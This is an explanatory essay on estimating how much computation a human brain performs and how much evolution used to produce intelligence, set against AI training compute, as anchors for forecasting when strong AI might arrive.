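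Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that needing a new design wouldn't delay strong AI much. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T, and a one-in-four chance of ending within T/3. The transformer is nine years old, which implies a one-in-four chance of an equally important advance within three years. AI companies already have the hardware to scale up such an advance, and would probably turn to it only if language models stopped improving. Progress would then continue from where it had left off. This prediction of gradual progress conflicts with Byrnes's view mainly over whether the new design would need that hardware.

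The sizes of existing models can't refute Byrnes's estimate, because they are upper bounds and he predicts something smaller. One commenter on his essay instead compared the brain's storage with a GPU's memory. At one byte each, the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would fill 100 TB, about 3,000 times the memory of even a large gaming GPU (about 32 GB). But a synapse may hold less than a byte, and trained networks can be compressed a good deal with little loss in performance. Byrnes's estimate, for its part, rests on his own view of which computations the brain performs, and neuroscientists don't agree on what those are.

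## How much computation a human brain does

Synapses compute as well as store information. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to thousands of synapses, and each one makes the neuron on its far side slightly more or less likely to fire. Multiplying the number of these events per second by the number of arithmetic operations needed to imitate one gives an estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP/s. Neither number is well known, so people have also tried to estimate the brain's computation from the eye, the brain's energy use and the communication between its cells.

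Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about these four methods and summarised the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He wanted to know how fast a computer has to be to do the brain's tasks. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the brain has no FLOP/s figure of its own to measure.

### Counting spikes

The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and many earlier estimates used an average of about that. But spikes cost energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes a second, and that at 1.8 they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settled on a range of 0.1 to 1:

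(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 events per second

In the simplest model of a spike reaching a synapse, the computer adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, partly because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over time. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The cost depends on how much detail the model includes:

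| Model of a neuron | Work per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in an ordinary artificial network | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP every ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the cell's electrical currents | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed cell model | 10^7 FLOP every ms | 10^21 |
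| The detailed cell model itself (very rough) | 10^10 FLOP every ms | 10^24 |

Carlsmith stopped at 10^17 because he thought the Hodgkin–Huxley equations were more than the brain's tasks require. Simpler models predict the firing of real neurons fairly well, and artificial networks do impressive things with the crude units in the first row. He guessed that learning and chemical signals outside the synapses would not add much, because most of those processes are slower or less precise.

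Estimates of the brain's computation depend on how much biological detail a model must include, and there is no natural place to stop adding it. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that imitating the brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s if a model of whole populations of neurons were enough, and 10^43 FLOP/s if the model had to follow single molecules. Some neuroscientists start from a simple model and add a detail only when evidence shows that it matters, while others start from the full biology and remove a detail only when evidence shows that it doesn't. Since there is little evidence either way, their estimates differ largely because of where they start.

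Better data alone may not settle how much computation a brain does. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

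### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec avoided the question of detail by asking what a piece of the brain achieves and how much computing a machine needs to achieve the same. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robots already had programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second.
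2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14.

This is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He was counting on efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons at a time without imitating them individually.

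The third step depends on the retina only detecting edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. Carlsmith looked at neural networks that predict the signals in the optic nerve more fully, and estimated that they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. These networks may use more operations than necessary, since nobody designed them to use as few as possible.

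The fourth step is no more certain. The brain is a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume, mass or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by this range gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and multiplying the neural-network figures by it gives 10^16 to 10^20.

The same approach works for the visual cortex, where the comparison is with programs that recognise objects in photographs. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient one, takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposed that human-level recognition would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called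 his inputs "very made-up", and other plausible values gave him estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Energy and traffic

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer using the same power could do only about 10^21 FLOP/s with eight-bit numbers.

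This would be an upper bound on the requirement if every useful step in the brain erased at least as many bits as the arithmetic that replaces it. Nobody has shown that, and in theory a machine can do any calculation while erasing very few bits. Even so, several of the experts Carlsmith asked were confident that the requirement is far below 10^21, because the brain spends so much of its energy on other things. For example, a long nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to carry a spike.

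The last method compares how much information moves within brains and within computers. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike through a synapse as one message and estimated that the brain handles 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 messages a second. Eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 FLOP for each message they could handle in a standard test, so a brain with the same ratio would do about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Christiano made a looser comparison and concluded that the brain moves no more information than one V100, an NVIDIA chip that does 10^14 FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith had not checked either.

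He gave the most weight to the estimate from counting spikes, which ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21. He warned that he was not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

The estimate also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and a fast enough connection to it, to keep up with the arithmetic. This is often harder to achieve than the arithmetic itself. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the network's wiring at every time step.

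### From running a brain to raising one

A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, does

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's full range for the brain's running speed gives an estimate of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for the computation a person does while growing up and getting an education.

AI companies have passed all of these figures. According to Our World in Data, the research group Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 940 times the central figure for a human upbringing and nine times the top of the range. Epoch AI has to estimate most such numbers from hardware, model size or test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* says the least certain estimates could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. Even if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is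 31 times too high, its training took 30 times the central figure.

Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating back from GPT-6 Astra at that rate suggests that the largest training runs passed 10^24 operations around the middle of 2022 and 10^26 in the spring of 2025.

Some strong models need less than that. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

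In 2022, developers could train a model with 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for a human lifetime of learning, but nobody trained a strong AI. Either the brain does more computation than Carlsmith thought likely, or it uses its computation better than the networks of 2022 did. The second explanation is more plausible, because the brain starts with a design that evolution has already tested and learns from millions of words, while a language model needs trillions. Ajeya Cotra therefore gave the lifetime figure only a small weight in her forecast of AI timelines.

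Training a person also takes little computation relative to running one. Raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about twenty times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. For AI systems, the analyst Holden Karnofsky has put the same ratio at several hundred million. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but that our ancestors would have died long before finishing. If so, childhood is far too short to make full use of the brain, and the 10^24 FLOP a brain performs in childhood are a poor guide to how much training a network of similar size needs.

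### Moravec's dates

Estimates of the computation the brain uses to run or to learn are upper bounds only for someone who already has the brain's algorithm. Yudkowsky objects to forecasts from brain hardware in general for the same reason. Moravec's forecasts are the longest-running test of this problem, since he made them over three decades and recorded how they changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

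| Written | Operations per second | Basis | Machine he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10^12 | Switching in brains and circuits | A million linked microprocessors, within ten years of a crash programme |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by neurons | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The 1988 estimate in the table doesn't quite follow from its stated basis. His 1998 book gives 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's computation by 1,000, for a total of 10^12. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because most neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina.

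His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, also projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. This projection was only for hardware, though Yudkowsky treats it as a forecast of strong AI at about that time. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) says that he had predicted in the 1988 book that humanlike performance would take forty years, until about 2028, and would come on computers that many researchers could afford. He thought nobody would devote a supercomputer to making one artificial person when there were millions of inexpensive real people.

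The hardware arrived earlier than expected. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10^13 operations per second. No strong AI followed, because nobody had a program for it. Cheap machines also arrived on time or early. By 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and ran ten times as fast as Moravec, in 1988, had called for at that price.

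Moravec knew that AI depended on more than hardware, but he thought hardware determined how fast it progressed. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for strong AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec didn't believe this, having watched one of those computers take hours to match the views from a robot's two eyes. Computers for AI research stayed at about a million instructions per second until around 1990. Once they were a hundred times faster, robots began to do things they had long been unable to do, such as driving long distances at speed.

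In an exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progresses. If it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others. Hanson clearly meant this as an absurd result, but the leading AI companies have partly done it by giving a small number of people enormous machines, and progress has been fast. They use the machines mainly for training, as Moravec foresaw. He expected factories to train robots on computers a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own, then copy the results into each robot.

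### Does capability follow compute?

In 2022 the AI writer Jacob Cannell argued that the missing algorithm matters less than it seems. He proposed that the intelligence of a successful brain or artificial network is roughly proportional to the total computation it does while learning, which is its speed multiplied by its learning time. He collected 17 examples, including these:

| Learner | Total operations |
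|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a program that plays the game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

The ranking looks sensible across fourteen orders of magnitude. Cannell takes this as evidence that no special trick separates people from other animals. The human brain has the same main parts as other primates' brains, and there was little time for new ones to evolve. In his view, our ancestors' brains grew large enough, and learned for long enough, to pass on language and technology, and culture accounts for the rest of the difference. He expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

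The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Cannell chose the examples and judged their intelligence himself, and there is no agreed way to rank a Minecraft program against a cat. He also considered only successful systems. He did include the computers that ran the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which did about 5 × 10^28 operations, more than any brain, and learned nothing. His point was that computation limits what a system can learn but doesn't guarantee that it learns anything. Some animals also need extra explanation. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the cortex as people do, yet they have never developed technology. Cannell thinks this is partly because they grow up faster and the open ocean offers little to learn from.

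Events since 2022 fit Cannell's view better than the expectation that AI would stall until somebody discovered how the brain works. Language models trained with more computation than a brain performs during a human upbringing now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But capability can't be simply proportional to training computation. GPT-6 Astra's training took 94 times Cannell's figure for a human brain, while McCandlish says that some of the Claude models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP also advanced the state of the art. Better methods and data have also let developers reach the same performance with much less computation, as when nanochat matched GPT-2. Compute predicts capability fairly well when everyone uses similar methods, but Cannell's table can't show how much computation a very different method would save.

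### One graphics card

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, is enough to run an AGI at human speed. The AGI must be able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but Byrnes allows people a few years after discovering the method to make it efficient. The median forecast on the website Metaculus for a less demanding kind of AGI was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, several thousand times what the card can do.

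He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes and lowers the inputs. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because only some neurons have thousands of synapses each, and he thinks one FLOP per event is enough. That leaves at most about 10^14 FLOP/s. He then takes off perhaps another factor of 100, "without justification", for the difference between running the brain's algorithm directly and simulating the cells that run it. He illustrates this difference with the Super Nintendo games console, which had a 3-megahertz chip. An attempt to emulate the console perfectly strained a PC running a thousand times faster, but less exact emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

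The people who wrote the rougher programs could check whether a game still worked, but nobody knows which details of the brain are safe to drop, so the factor of 100 is a guess. Byrnes doesn't need the factor, though, because the card does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is close to his figure before he applied it.

Memory is a bigger problem for him. He argued at first that an adult brain holds no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, that this compresses to 10^10 bits, and that the rest of the cortex is similar. As a check, remembering 100 bits a second for 25 years also comes to about 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for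 word. He also conceded that a learner needs spare capacity for ideas that turn out to be wrong. He kept his 75% estimate, although 100 gigabytes is six times the memory he had assumed for the PC.

Cannell, who read a draft, objected that compressing memories so tightly would require extra computation, and that training an AGI would take about a thousand graphics cards because of its memory needs. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and still seems to use about a tenth as much computation per thought as the matching part of the cortex. His comparison treats one word from GPT-3 as equivalent to a thought that takes a person 0.3 seconds.

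If Byrnes is right about the speed, a human upbringing takes 10^14 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. One card would take 38 years to do this much computation. A thousand cards could finish in two weeks, if the learning can be divided among them.

His greatest concern is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use brute force instead. Current language models partly fit that description. Training them takes far more computation than a human upbringing, but running them takes surprisingly little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token at about two operations each, so writing ten tokens a second takes around 10^12 FLOP/s. That is a tenth of the low end of Carlsmith's range and about 1% of what the card can do. The model can't run on a gaming PC because its weights take up 0.8 to 0.9 terabytes.

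## Evolution as an upper limit on the search for intelligence

An estimate of the brain's computing speed helps only people who know what program to run. Evolution produced such a program without any understanding, through random variation and natural selection. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a 1976 passage in which Moravec took encouragement from this. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the existence of several intelligent species should make us just as confident about building intelligence. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument as two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

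### Two arguments from one fact

Shulman and Bostrom split this into two arguments that need different support. They call one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

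"Non-hard" means roughly that most planets with life would evolve human-level intelligence, because a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains. If the second premise is false, we may owe our existence to an unlikely accident that engineers can't count on repeating.

The third premise is plausible because engineers, as Turing hoped, can search less blindly than evolution does. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. But this confidence in engineers needs support from something other than evolution, and a person with enough of it doesn't need the argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

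The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises, but the others are replaced by the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, the natural selection that produced us. Engineers could then use a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a population of candidate designs, tests them and breeds from the best. They would not have to understand the result. If this would work, the computation it takes is an upper bound on the training compute needed for strong AI.

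### A billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that computation by counting neurons. They left out bacteria and everything else that lived before nervous systems evolved, because they thought that engineers could skip the chemistry of living cells and that the key insights for AI lie in how brains are built.

The world has about 10^19 insects. A fruit fly has 10^5 neurons and a honeybee nearly 10^6, but many smaller insects have only a few thousand, so giving every insect a fruit fly's brain is generous. That makes 10^24 neurons, and a further factor of ten for all other animals makes 10^25. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Simulating a billion years in one year means running 10^9 times faster than life, so the computer needs

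10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOP/s per neuron)

The last factor depends on how much detail the model includes:

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons at a time | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
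| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top end follows from their inputs, but the bottom end should be about 10^34. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only one operation every quarter of an hour.

The correction strengthens their case. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that rate would bring the supercomputer to about 10^31 FLOP/s, just about reaching the published lower estimate. They nevertheless concluded that a century would not be enough. With the corrected estimate of 10^34, this is clearly right, because the supercomputer would still be a thousand times too slow.

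Cotra later got a total close to the corrected bottom end by counting worms instead of insects. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this sum is a nematode, a tiny roundworm. Cotra gave the result only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the figure as 10^45, which is not Cotra's number but matches the one Ege Erdil estimated from the Earth's energy supply in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*.

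Erdil started from the 4 × 10^24 joules a year that the Earth takes in from the sun and radiates away. By Landauer's principle, that much energy allows at most 10^47 bit erasures a year at the temperature of outer space. He lowered this to 10^36 FLOP a year because the Earth is a hundred times warmer than space, each operation takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more than the minimum energy, and life uses little of the sunlight. Over a billion years, this comes to 10^45 FLOP.

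Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by assuming that the Earth converts energy into computation no more efficiently than a human brain does. They report an upper estimate of 6 × 10^40, but the assumption alone gives a much higher figure. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, and a billion years of the Earth's energy at that rate would allow 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Their estimate presumably also discounts heavily for energy that never reached a nervous system.

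### Worms, parasites and free scenery

Nematode worms do nearly all the computation in Cotra's figure. Today's 8 billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, do almost as much as all the nematodes, but there were no people for most of the period the figure covers. People also account for very little of Shulman and Bostrom's total. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million people, with less than a ten-millionth of the neurons in that total.

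Ahuja and Schmidt point out that this makes the comparison with AI odd. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the world's nematodes perform in two seconds. By the same conversion, they would match GPT-6 Astra's training in about a minute and a half. Most of those worms belong to lineages that never led to people, so our ancestors gained nothing from what evolved in them. Leaving out small animals altogether would still be a mistake, because our ancestors were small animals for a long time, and the basic workings of neurons evolved then.

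Evolution was also not directed at producing intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving in response. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, for example by giving the simulated animals a series of gradually harder intelligence tests, which might also take far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life.

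Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no way to choose between these figures. They thought the argument from evolutionary algorithms might need savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude, and doubted that it would succeed. The gap has since narrowed at the low end. GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is between 14 and 15 orders of magnitude below the lowest estimate in the table, but about 25 below the highest.

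The figure could also be too low, an objection the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere raised to Cotra's estimate. Neurons only do something useful if they have a body to control and surroundings to react to. Evolution already had both, but a computer would have to simulate them. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the computer game Minecraft, or a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, for the whole period would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is at most a few trillionths of 10^41, but a single game of Minecraft is too small to hold 10^21 worms, so the real addition could be larger.

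Suppose the builders use as much computing power for the environment as for the neurons, which is 10^25 FLOP/s in Cotra's version. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, which is plenty for the scenery of a video game. But a square metre contains two million nematodes on average, which leaves only 10,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's body and the soil around it.

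Simulating everything in full detail is infeasible. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* estimates that it would take about 10^60 FLOP, assuming one operation per second for every atom, and Ahuja and Schmidt think that one operation per second is far too few. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such detail is necessary. AI programs often learn in very abstract worlds, and an artificial environment that rewards reasoning may well work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and good eyesight. Evolving physical robots in the real world would remove the need for a simulation, but could take millions of years.

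Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, raised a different problem. Evolution searched through brains that have more complicated wiring than the artificial networks of 2020 and can change their structure during life. Nobody knows how to specify that range of designs, and a rerun that searched a range with no good design in it would fail however long it ran. So 10^41 FLOP is not a strict upper bound, because it assumes that somebody could describe the right search and run its environment with little compute, and that evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky.

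### Everyone lives where it worked

It is hard to rule out that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Shulman suggests that a naive engineer might see that both intelligence and sonar (in bats and dolphins) evolved here and conclude that neither is very hard to evolve. The inference is sound for sonar, because we would not expect to find sonar here if it were very improbable. But even if only one planet in 10^1000 produced intelligent life, its inhabitants would still find that intelligence had evolved there. This is an *observation selection effect*, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result.

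Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose the universe has 1,000 planets with life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 100 of them produce a civilisation, all of the same size. If it is hard, only one does. You start out thinking the two theories are equally likely, then notice that you live in a civilisation.

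Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from a reference class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. On both theories, every observer in that class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. You were certain to find yourself on such a planet whichever theory is true, so the odds remain even.

Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for theories with many observers. The easy theory has 100 times as many observers, so it becomes 100 times as likely as the other. Shulman compares this to a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one random telephone number if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is much more likely. People who reject the assumption deny that existing is like getting a call.

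Your existence did not guarantee that you would find clever animals outside your own line of descent. If such animals live on 90% of civilised planets when intelligence is easy to evolve and on 9% when it is hard, finding some on yours multiplies the odds that it is easy by ten under both rules.

| What you know | Chance that intelligence is easy (self-sampling) | Chance that intelligence is easy (self-indication) |
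|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Intelligence evolved here | 50% | 99% |
| Clever animals evolved here separately | 91% | 99.9% |

Self-indication supports the evolutionary argument almost too strongly. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000 under the hard theory, the rule favours the easy theory by a factor of up to 10^1000 before any fossil evidence is considered. Shulman and Bostrom remark that a believer in the rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy theory, even if all other evidence favoured the hard one by a trillion trillion to one. The rule also implies that anyone who thinks there might be infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are. Many people see such results as a reason to reject the rule.

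Even under this rule, the theories on which intelligence evolves most easily fit the evidence less well. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find that it had taken more than four billion years, as it did on Earth. And if it were common, another civilisation might have settled our planet before we appeared, unless space travel is impossible or civilisations tend to destroy themselves first.

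### Octopuses and crows

Under self-sampling, the conclusion depends on evidence like that in the last row of the table. In *convergent evolution*, lineages independently develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, and they remember, use tools and signal to each other visually. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago, and they use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

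Observers could exist even if octopuses and crows had never become clever. Evolution therefore can't have needed extraordinary luck to turn the worm from which both descend into an animal that learns, remembers and uses tools, unless the worm itself was extraordinary.

Nervous systems evolved only once in the ancestry of humans and octopuses, before the two lines split, so the step that produced them could have been arbitrarily improbable. The worm that was their last common ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made larger brains possible later. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many forms in many lineages, but all of them use a family of proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat every human player and be useless for anything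 else.

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because the first species to evolve it may prevent others from doing so. Humans have driven many animals to extinction and occupy the niche that a second toolmaking species would need.

### Five locks in one hour

The timing of evolution also provides evidence for both sides. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is probably rare. We know of nothing that links the average time intelligence takes to evolve to the lifetime of a star, so the average is likely to be either much shorter or much longer than the roughly 5.5 billion years for which the Earth can support life. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared early, but we appeared after about four fifths of that time had passed. The average is therefore probably far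 longer, and most planets stop being able to support life before intelligence evolves.

Hanson showed that the same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. In his example, someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about the people who succeed. In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three hard ones each take about a quarter of an hour. This would be true even if one of the hard locks normally took a million years. The time left over at the end is, on average, about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

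In evolution, a *hard step* is one that would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps in a row within a short time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that produce intelligence while they are habitable, the share that do so in the first four fifths of their habitable period is therefore 0.8^n. That is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven, about 1% for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred. We can be fairly sure that evolution did not need hundreds of hard steps, and Shulman estimates that it needed between zero and seven.

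This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. It also can't detect one way that intelligence could be rare. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly everywhere, but most are of a type that can't be extended and that crowds out any better type. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but the timing of evolution on those planets would not look unusual.

Erdil thinks that none of the hard steps came between apes and people, because that transition happened too quickly. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that any particular one took less than 10 million years is about 1%. But this assumes that the wait began with the apes. If crows, octopuses or early primates already had everything necessary, the wait may have lasted for hundreds of millions of years before ending in our line. Shulman therefore leaves open the possibility of a single hard step between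 clever animals and people. He and Bostrom rule out only the possibility that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Some researchers doubt that there were any hard steps. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) describes recent work that gives the environment a larger role and suggests that the supposed hard steps may not be so improbable. For example, if complex animals had to wait for oxygen to build up in the air, their late arrival is not evidence that they were unlikely to evolve.

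Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The self-sampling assumption gives the premise mixed or moderate support, mostly for the period after nervous systems appeared. This helps the argument from problem difficulty more than the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because running those algorithms would still take an enormous computer.

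### How much to add for luck

They did not say how far luck should raise the estimate of computation. The simplest correction is to multiply the estimate by the number of planets that fail for each one that succeeds. Hanson's later model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand until others can see them, implies about one such civilisation for every 10^20 planets. Multiplying Cotra's figure by 10^20 would give 10^61 FLOP.

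That is far too pessimistic if the hard-steps model is right, as Erdil worked out after a remark by the AI researcher John Schulman. Schulman had observed that running many short searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer, because a longer search can build on what it has already found. With n hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2^n. To raise a chance of 1 in 10^20 to roughly even odds, the builders therefore have to run the simulation about 10^(20/n) times as long:

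| Hard steps | Extra computation | Cotra's figure becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimated about six hard steps, with 3 to 12 plausible, and they put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. Oddly, the more hard steps there were, the less the builders need to add, because extra time helps with all of them at once.

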